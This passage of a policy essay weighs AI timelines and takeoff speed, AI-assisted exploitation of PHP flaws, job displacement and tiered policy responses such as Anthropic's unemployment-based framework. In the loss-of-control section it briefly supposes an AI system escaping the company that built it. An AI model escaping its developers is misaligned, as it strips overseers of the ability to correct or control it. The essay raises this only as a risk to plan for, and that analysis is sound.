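All these arguments depend on powerful AI changing the world soon after it exists. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree that it will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. He predicts that, for labour, "everything will change yet mostly stay the same". If that is right, a breakthrough in 2027 need not bring upheaval in 2028, and AI's muted effect on employment so far is to be expected.

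Ord suggests one reason for the delay. He asked Wiblin to think of a superintelligence fresh from the data centre as the most gifted graduate who ever lived. It could get an entry-level job anywhere, but Apple wouldn't make it chief executive, because it wouldn't know the company's culture and nobody there would have learned to trust it. Some skills come only from living through events, such as a recession or a public scandal. Ord guesses that AI would need six months to 20 years after entering a company to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job.

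Delays that varied this much would spread out the job losses even if the technology arrived all at once. If the delays for the 9 million jobs in the earlier example were distributed evenly between six months and 20 years, AI would take over about 460,000 jobs a year, which is much closer to the 30-year case than to the three-year one. But the delays might be shorter than Ord's range, because thousands of copies of an AI could pool what they learned in thousands of companies, and simulations could replace some experience. Ord points out that the copies still couldn't learn from events that hadn't happened yet.

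Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, raises the possibility that nobody can develop AGI in a laboratory. If AI can master most jobs only by doing them, capability and adoption have to grow together. AGI would then arrive late, and much of the disruption would come before it.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra argues that the disagreement about AI risk is "secretly still mostly about timelines". Cotra writes that people used to argue about whether AGI was 20 years or more than a century away. Now even many sceptics expect it within ten years, but Cotra thinks the disagreement about risk is as wide as ever because these sceptics also expect the outside world to change very slowly.

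Cotra illustrates the difference by imagining that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, each year would bring. People who expect a fast takeoff think little would change outside the data centres for some months, and then centuries' worth of inventions would arrive within months or even days. People who expect a "slow" takeoff think AI would first have to automate factories, but the world would still be unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra suspects most sceptics think research would speed up modestly or merely avoid slowing down.

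How much of a lead in weapons a country would gain from a lead in AI affects how severe almost every other disruption would be. If a six-month lead in AI put the first country to develop AGI centuries ahead in weapons, it could dictate terms to all the others. The balance of power might hardly change if its weapons were only about a year ahead.

Cotra is right that people who claim to ignore timelines often rely on one. Anyone who picks one of the economic scenarios for 2030 is doing so. But part of the disagreement is about the size of the change rather than its speed. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* contrasts Paul Christiano, who in 2023 saw a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to surround the sun with solar panels and capture all its energy, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected AI to add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. Even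 at the top of Cowen's range, the economy after 50 years would be only about 28% larger than it would have been without AI, so waiting longer wouldn't produce the change Christiano described.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite fit Cotra's description either. They define AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable tasks, and they expect progress towards it to take decades too. The sceptics who expect AGI within a few years often use a less demanding definition, which makes the gap between AGI and real change look longer than it is.

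### Harm that doesn't wait for adoption

Employers can slow job losses by being cautious about AI, but they can't make criminals and spies do the same. In 2024, security researchers found bugs in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Nobody could see a way to exploit the bugs, so they stayed unfixed. Another team, working with AI, then developed working attacks (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The team told the PHP Foundation, and the largest hosting companies received fixes privately before the emergency public release on 21 October 2026.

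Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that the flaws let an attacker take full control of a server, and that government websites in Europe and elsewhere had gone offline. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* listed Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the biggest sites affected. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that banks in Japan had gone offline.

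The mass attack that many people expected had not come by 26 October, when SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread exploitation and no publicly known break-in at a real organisation. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. The confirmed successes were 35 intrusions into decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy to attack.

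Some real attacks had already succeeded by then. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported on 29 October that the security firm Dream had found 24 compromised firewalls, most of them broken into on 23 and 24 October. Dream believes the attackers were Chinese and found signs that they had used AI models. The attackers had narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets and concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

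None of this required AI to be in wide use. One research team could create the danger and a small group of attackers could exploit it, because PHP had spread across the internet over decades. Defenders had to update millions of servers. Slow diffusion protects office workers from AI, but it leaves everyone exposed to hackers for longer, since the fixes have to spread too. Narayanan's advice to policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion therefore makes sense even to someone who expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan does.

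The episode is weaker evidence about how severe such harm would be. Much of the disruption came from organisations taking their own sites down, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. Whittaker credits the good outcome partly to the secrecy, which largely held, and partly to luck, because the bugs were hard to exploit. The case also involves only two flaws in one programming language, and attackers elsewhere may have gone further. Bosch (2026) reported on 4 December, in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*, that US officials believe intruders used an AI-powered tool in recent breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

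### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

The link between early AGI and severe job loss is fairly weak, because severity depends on how fast employers replace people, and the date of AGI is a poor guide to that. Later arrival could even cause worse disruption. If AGI arrived next year, many companies would still have to reorganise their work before they could use it. If it arrived in 2045, most companies would have used AI for two decades and might be able to replace a whole department with a software update. Workers would have had longer to prepare, but the job losses could be more sudden.

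Harm from misuse can follow soon after the capability arrives, so earlier arrival means earlier danger, but it is much less clear whether it means worse danger. If the capability arrives early, old software will still be full of unfixed flaws and there will be few defences against engineered diseases. Defences will be better later, but computing power will also be cheaper, with many more people able to use it. The outcome depends largely on whether defenders get each new capability before attackers do. The PHP researchers apparently were ahead of most attackers, though Amazon saw some exploitation before the fixes became public. Defenders can lose a lead of a few months at any date, but they lose it more easily when AI is improving fast.

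Earlier arrival is most strongly linked to worse disruption in the case of loss of control. Both reasons for the link apply, since fast progress makes a dangerous system harder to supervise and an early date leaves less time to learn how to align it. Slow adoption offers little protection, because an AI system could escape from the company that built it before anybody else had used it. However, today's models may be unusually easy to align, which would be a reason to prefer an earlier date. Forethought compared 2027, 2035 and 2045 and preferred 2035 to 2045, though its reasons had more to do with who would hold power. A later date also helps only if people use the time for alignment research. Without it, five more years would leave the risk roughly the same, and far more developers could by then afford to build the system.

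## When severity should change policy, and whether policy can wait for it

Worse disruption often calls for more of the same policy. If twice as many people lose their jobs to AI, the government pays out twice as much in unemployment benefit. Sometimes, though, a severe case calls for a different policy, and officials who planned for the mild case will have prepared the wrong one. This can happen when the disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, when it lasts, when nobody can reverse it, or when a measure that helps in mild cases does harm in severe ones.

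### When more of the same stops working

In a country whose employers can absorb 300,000 displaced workers a month, retraining would still work if AI displacement rose from 100,000 to 200,000 workers a month, but the government would need twice as many training places. If AI displaced 600,000 a month, the number of people waiting for work would grow by 300,000 every month and reach 3.6 million after a year. Training would help some of them get hired sooner, but it would reduce the total only if it led employers to create more jobs. The government would then have to slow the displacement or support people who have no work to go to.

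In its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) accepts that retraining and job matching may not restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. If disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would support rules and incentives that make firms displace workers more gradually. These would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors.

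*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives an economic argument for acting on firms directly. A firm that replaces its staff keeps the savings but bears only a small part of the loss when those people stop buying things. Firms therefore automate more than is good even for their combined profits. In the paper's model, a tax on automation corrects this completely, while retraining and giving workers shares in the firm correct it partly. A basic income doesn't correct it, because it doesn't change what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. A government that had prepared only a basic income could support people who lost their jobs but couldn't stop firms from cutting too many jobs.

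How a government can pay for its response depends on whether the disruption lasts. It can borrow to get people through a two-year slump, but it needs a permanent source of money if demand for human work never recovers. Taxes on wages would be a poor source. Suppose a country taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. When workers receive 60% of national income, the government collects 24% of national income in tax. If their share falls to 45%, as in the extreme scenario for 2030, it collects just under 22%. The economy in that scenario is about a third larger than it would be without AI, so total revenue still rises, but the increase would cover only about 40% of the cost of compensating knowledge workers. The rest would have to come from new taxes or cuts elsewhere.

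Irreversible harm calls for prevention. If an AI system gives bad financial advice, a court can make the company pay, and the threat of paying gives the company a reason to be careful. That approach fails if the system helps somebody start a pandemic, because no payment would undo the deaths and the company couldn't afford to compensate for them anyway. To prevent such harm, the government needs the power to test a model and stop its release. In a companion framework on advanced AI, Anthropic proposes similar government authority to block dangerous deployments.

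Tax credits for firms that keep their staff can help in a short slump by preserving jobs that will soon be useful again. If the disruption is permanent, they become harmful, because they pay firms to maintain jobs that produce little and keep people's incomes tied to employment when fewer and fewer people can find it. Basic income becomes more suitable as disruption gets more severe. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes it as expensive and possibly bad for productivity and the supply of labour, but accepts that some form of it may become necessary if AI automates all or nearly all work. Discouraging people from working does much less damage when few jobs are available.

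### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's framework is the most explicit attempt to match policy to severity. It covers only the United States. Its main trigger is the unemployment rate, chosen because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. In the first tier, unemployment is about 5%, but workers may be changing jobs faster than usual. In the second, it is about 10%, the level of a bad recession. The third begins when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks while the economy produces record output.

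Before any of the tiers, Anthropic wants better statistics on how firms use AI, a small government unit to interpret them and flag early warnings, and new computer systems for paying unemployment insurance. A dash in the table means Anthropic names no particular change at that tier.

| Measure | About 5% | About 10% | Above historical peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital accounts | Extend towards all working-age adults | – | Possibly a dramatic expansion |
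| Insurance against lower wages in a new job | Introduce, with a cap and time limit | – | Higher cap, longer duration |
| Tax credits for keeping and redeploying staff | Introduce | – | – |
| Training | Grants for programmes connected to employers | Subsidised retraining in the worst-hit industries | – |
| Unemployment insurance | – | Longer benefits, automatically and in every state | Longer still, with payments moving towards a common floor |
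| Basic needs relief | – | Payments to people whose benefits have run out and to new workers who can't find jobs | Also for people with too little work or who never qualified for benefits |
| Limits on the pace of displacement | – | Regulations and incentives for all firms | – |
| Public spending on care, teaching and similar work | – | Higher relief payments for people who take such jobs | Substantial expansion |
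| New taxes and ways of sharing income | – | – | Candidates for study |

The capital accounts would give every American investments that grow with the economy. The government has already begun to open such accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults entering work and to people in the jobs most exposed to AI, and would let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or move house.

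Most of the other measures in the first tier help people change jobs. Anthropic would also help states make it easier to enter licensed occupations and pay for better systems for matching workers with vacancies. The evidence for these measures is uneven. American studies found that wage insurance got more people back into work, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, while short programmes designed with particular employers have raised incomes significantly.

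At 10%, the priority moves to income support. Anthropic favours longer unemployment benefits partly because extensions during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. That evidence comes from slumps in which the jobs eventually returned, so it supports extending benefits in a temporary shock more strongly than in a lasting one.

The clearest withdrawal comes in the third tier. Unemployment insurance normally pays people in proportion to their former wages, so a lawyer gets more than a receptionist. Anthropic thinks this becomes hard to justify when neither has had a job for years, and would move everybody towards the same basic amount. It also expects to phase out some measures from the first two tiers because they strengthen the link between income and employment. The tax credits for keeping staff are probably the best candidate. Wage insurance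 also rewards people for having a job, but Anthropic would expand it, so the framework doesn't consistently weaken that link.

The third tier is also the least finished. Anthropic isn't ready to advocate specific new taxes or ways of sharing income, but it names possibilities, including higher taxes on capital gains, levies on AI use, universal basic income and a public fund that owns part of the AI industry. It hasn't set the threshold either. Monthly unemployment in the United States peaked at 14.8% in April 2020, but estimates for 1933 are around 25%. A law that triggered the third tier at 15% would be very different from one that triggered it at 25%.

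### What other lists put first

Anthropic's earlier list, *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025), describes nine policy ideas from outside economists and other experts, which Anthropic did not necessarily endorse. It sorts them into ideas for nearly all scenarios, for moderate scenarios with measurable wage declines and job losses, and for fast-moving scenarios with dramatic job losses. None of these groups has a numerical threshold.

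Several ideas had changed position by June. In October, national funds that would invest in AI and give citizens a stake in its profits were listed for the fast-moving scenarios. In June these public funds were still in the highest tier, but individual accounts that could hold AI shares had moved to the lowest. Taxes on computing power or AI-generated text had moved up from the moderate group to the candidates for the highest tier. Faster permits for data centres and power lines were listed for nearly all scenarios in October but are missing from the June tiers.

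The October list also shows how much a single programme might have to grow. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning proposed help for workers displaced by automation, initially costing about $700 million a year. If companies kept attributing layoffs to AI at the rate they have since 2023, that would provide roughly $12,000 per displaced worker. If nearly 14% of American workers lost their jobs over four years, as in the extreme scenario, it would provide about $120. Mittal and Manning sensibly propose building in ways to enlarge the programme, but one fifty or a hundred times as large would also need far more staff and a different source of money.

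*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), a July review published by the DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven economic policies by how well they protect people's welfare and resilience, whether they give people agency and democratic power, how feasible they are, and how durable they are across scenarios. Anthropic chooses measures to suit a given level of unemployment, whereas Jacobs and Imas start with a measure and judge it partly by whether it would still be useful if conditions changed. Their approach is more helpful to a legislature that can pass only one big reform and doesn't know which level of unemployment is coming.

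A separate Google DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, takes this approach further. It uses multiple AI agents to assess 24 measures under conditions ranging from mild shocks to an economy without human labour. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose earnings fall below a certain level.

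Suppose the guaranteed minimum is $12,000 and the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Somebody with no earnings gets $12,000. Somebody whose pay drops from $30,000 to $16,000 gets $4,000, although unemployment insurance would usually pay nothing because that person still has a job. Total payments rise automatically as earnings fall, so Congress doesn't have to decide which tier the country has reached. The weakness is that the program costs the most when taxes on wages bring in the least.

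Both publishers develop AI, since the DeepMind Institute is part of Google DeepMind. They know more than most about what is coming, but they also have a financial interest in how governments respond. Anthropic acknowledges that taxes on AI use would reduce its profits and says it is willing to pay its fair share. However, its most specific proposals mostly help workers adjust, and it leaves the taxes that would cost AI companies most for later study. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from Brookings, a research organisation that doesn't develop AI, divides its responses into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". It includes slowing AI's effects on work among the options from the start, whereas Anthropic would wait for something like 10% unemployment before supporting limits on the pace.

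### Disruption that the unemployment rate misses

Officials who wait for unemployment to rise may act too late. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects AI's impact to appear in wages before employment. Imas bases this on work with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg on when better AI changes whole organisations.

*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) distinguishes competence, or skill at individual tasks such as coding, from coordination, the ability of AI agents to work together. The paper suggests that the most visible change may come from coordination, which most benchmarks don't measure. Officials who watch only unemployment and benchmark scores could therefore see little change until agents cooperate well enough to replace whole teams.

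The economic scenarios for 2030 show that the unemployment rate can badly understate the disruption. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income has fallen by a quarter, yet overall unemployment only reaches Anthropic's second tier. In the version where wages adjust instantly, knowledge workers earn far less than they would without AI, but so few of them are unemployed that the government would still be in the first tier.

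The unemployment rate can also fall because people give up looking for work. Suppose 12 out of 100 people in the labour force are unemployed. If four of them stop looking, there are officially eight unemployed people in a labour force of 96, a rate of 8.3%. The country drops below Anthropic's 10% level although nobody has found a job. This is a particular problem for the third tier, because Anthropic's description of it includes people who search for more than two years and then stop.

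Anthropic acknowledges that unemployment is an incomplete measure and wants governments also to watch wages, underemployment, labour-force participation and labour's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for these. Average wages can also rise because lower-paid workers lose their jobs. A firm with five senior employees on $100,000 and five juniors on $50,000 pays an average of $75,000. If AI leads the firm to lay off two juniors, the average rises 8% to about $81,000, though nobody has received a raise. Since the first signs of AI's effect on jobs are among young workers, officials would need to follow the same people over time instead of comparing averages.

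### How early a severity trigger has to fire

Even a perfect measure of severity wouldn't help if the response took too long. The United States has had a programme to extend unemployment benefits automatically since 1970. Anthropic points out that its triggers can fire late and at different times in different states, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions too. During the pandemic, many states had old computer systems that couldn't handle the number of claims. These states took months to deliver the emergency help and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

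Building a better system takes longer still. Sarma and colleagues estimate in their RAND report that funding larger unemployment benefits, expanding retraining and creating benefits that people keep when they change jobs would take years of legislative and administrative work. Job losses could come faster. According to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, research suggests that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions. Firms may have a technology for years before a recession leads them to replace workers with it.

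Participants in RAND's crisis games reached a similar conclusion. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games about the economic and social effects of AGI, which RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could respond. RAND designed the scenarios to produce a crisis, so the games don't show how likely this is, but they do show that people who might have to respond didn't think they had the tools.

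Suppose a government wants each of three measures to be working by the time unemployment reaches 10%. The table gives the unemployment rate at which it would have to start each one, based on how long the measure takes.

| Time to put the measure in place | Unemployment rises by 0.5 points a year | Unemployment rises by 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.75% | 9% |
| 18 months | 9.25% | 7% |
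| 3 years | 8.5% | 4% |

The three-year measure should be triggered at 8.5% unemployment if the rise will be slow, but at 4% if it will be fast. American unemployment is already 4.0%, so a government that expects the faster rise should start now, while one that expects the slower rise could wait nine years. If unemployment jumped by six points in a year, no trigger based on it would be early enough for the three-year measure. Officials who choose a threshold are therefore forecasting timing, even if they think they are responding only to severity.

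A forecast with only a range of possible speeds is enough to show that the three-year measure can't safely wait for 8.5%. Much of the work is also useful even if AI never causes mass unemployment. A state that replaces its old benefits computers, for example, has a better system for the next ordinary recession.

Capital accounts depend even more on time. Anthropic puts them in the first tier because they have to start before the disruption is visible. If the government deposits $1,000 at the end of each year and the investments earn 5% a year after inflation, an account holds about $4,300 after four years, $21,600 after 15 and $66,400 after 30. For a worker earning $52,000 a year, that is about one month's pay after four years and 15 months' pay after 30. Shares in AI companies might grow much faster if AI transforms the economy, but they could also lose value, and four years leaves little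 time to recover. The accounts mainly prepare people for late disruption, which is why Anthropic insists on combining them with other support.

Laws on AI itself have the same problem. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Even if Congress had passed the bill that month, those measures would have started in about June 2028. Jurkovic thinks a pause may have to begin between about May and November 2027, so on that forecast they would start too late. Someone who shares Ord's median of 2038 could accept the delay and concentrate on getting the details right.

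Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announces a July statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, that combines concerns about severity and timing. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. A transformation of that size would be much less alarming if governments had another century to adapt.

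### Different signals for different kinds of policy

Sarma and colleagues suggest avoiding much of this problem by tying each kind of policy to its own signal. They think security measures should respond to what AI systems have shown they can do, support for innovation should continue regardless of forecasts, and help for workers should respond to effects that officials can observe in the economy.

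To assess security risks, a government needs access to models before their release and people who know how to test them. A model's success at an attack in a test isn't always enough to justify a restriction, because the attack may still be impractical in the real world. Officials also have to ask whether the new ability helps attackers more than defenders.

Policy that follows demonstrated capabilities still needs a timeline. Sarma and colleagues want security planners to assume that AI will arrive at the early end of the plausible range, because starting an evaluation team too soon does much less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous model. Following capabilities also works only if the demonstration comes before the harm. That is realistic for a model that can help design a pathogen, since specialists can test its knowledge, but less realistic for loss of control, where the first convincing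 demonstration might be the accident itself.

Innovation policy includes research funding, training and computing infrastructure. These take years to produce results, so a government that stopped and restarted them after every forecast would waste much of its money. This is a strong argument for steady funding to train scientists, but a weaker one for steady support that speeds up AI itself, because such support could bring the dangerous period forward. Sarma and colleagues write for American policymakers and treat American leadership in AI as a goal. Someone who wants a pause, as Holly Elmore does, wouldn't accept that innovation policy can ignore AI timelines.

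Economic policy can wait for evidence more easily, but this is true only of the payments themselves. A government has to build the system for making them beforehand, as the table of lead times shows. Sarma and colleagues also recognise that their gradual approach assumes disruption will unfold over years. If AI automated a large share of office work at once, there might be no comparable jobs for retrained workers to take.

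### The costs of preparing too early or too late

People who want faster preparation often argue that preparing too late does far more harm than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards and governments might respond with hasty and contradictory rules. If governments prepared now and it arrived in 2050, they would only have trained experts and built testing laboratories sooner than necessary, and these would have been useful anyway.

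Sarma and colleagues think this account leaves out the harm that strict rules can do. Such rules are easier for large companies to follow than for small ones, so they could concentrate power in a few AI developers. They could also prevent people from using AI for defence, or stop research that would have proved valuable. These losses are easy to ignore because nobody can count inventions that never happened. A planner could also use the argument to defend almost any precaution by pointing to a sufficiently terrible catastrophe.

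An example with invented numbers shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a testing laboratory costs 1 unit and a strict licensing system for AI models costs 15, mostly because some products would never be developed. Either would prevent a loss of 50 if an intelligence explosion happened before 2029, and would do nothing otherwise. The laboratory is worthwhile if the chance of an explosion by then is above 2% (1 ÷ 50), and the licensing system if it is above 30% (15 ÷ 50). Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%, so both should want the laboratory, but only Kokotajlo should want the licensing system.

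They would still have to agree on the cost of licensing, which nobody can measure. If it were 5 instead of 15, a chance above 10% would be enough to justify licensing, and Erdil should support it too. If the loss were 500 instead of 50, both measures would be worthwhile on either forecast. Greater severity can therefore settle a disagreement about dates, but only if people agree on how much greater it is and believe the measure would work.

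Sarma and colleagues use a similar distinction to sort policies. Some investments are robust, meaning they are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050, or through a different technology. Their examples are technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies depend on a timeline. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense if transformative AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it isn't. They want governments to state these assumptions openly and reconsider the policies when the evidence changes.

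Sarma and colleagues admit that many of these robust preparations would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and do the quickest things first. A testing team that starts with ten people and grows, for example, is more robust to short timelines than an institute that does nothing until its building opens. Robust measures may also be too weak if AI arrives very soon, as Jack Clark feared when he supported policies that nobody would regret. A government can reasonably begin with these measures, but it still has to decide how seriously to take forecasts for 2027.

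### Automatic triggers and human judgement

To avoid repeated arguments about dates, a government could decide in advance what it will do if a certain event happens. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity if it rose high enough. Legislators could pass the law before they knew whether mass job losses were coming. People who expect little disruption might support such a law more readily, since they would expect the tax never to take effect.

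Sarma and colleagues are sceptical about automatic tripwires for AI capabilities. AI systems have already passed professional examinations, reached the top of benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and gained users extremely quickly. None of this changed policy dramatically. It is hard to specify in advance which achievement will matter, people dispute its importance when it happens, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

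They still want governments to name events that would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI that completes multi-week software projects without help and AI that automates more than half of AI research. The first may be close. If METR's recent trend continues, the longest time horizon will reach two working weeks in about May 2027. Even then, officials could argue for months about whether success on METR's test tasks counted.

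The two kinds of trigger differ mostly in the response that should follow. When unemployment rises, the government knows that more people need money, and if it was a false alarm, it can stop the extra payments a few months later. An automatic rule suits this well, which is why Anthropic wants longer unemployment benefits to begin without a vote in Congress. When an AI model passes a test for dangerous capabilities, the right response might be better security at one company, a warning to hospitals or a halt to all training. Anyone writing a rule years in advance would probably choose the wrong one.

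But officials can ignore a trigger that only prompts them to reconsider, as happened with the earlier milestones. A government could reduce this danger by making the reassessment compulsory. Once a model produced an agreed test result, the responsible agency would have, say, 30 days to restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so. The agency would need the legal power to act and a list of options before the result appeared. It would also have to see the result before the company released the model, because otherwise a dangerous system could stay on sale throughout the 30 days.
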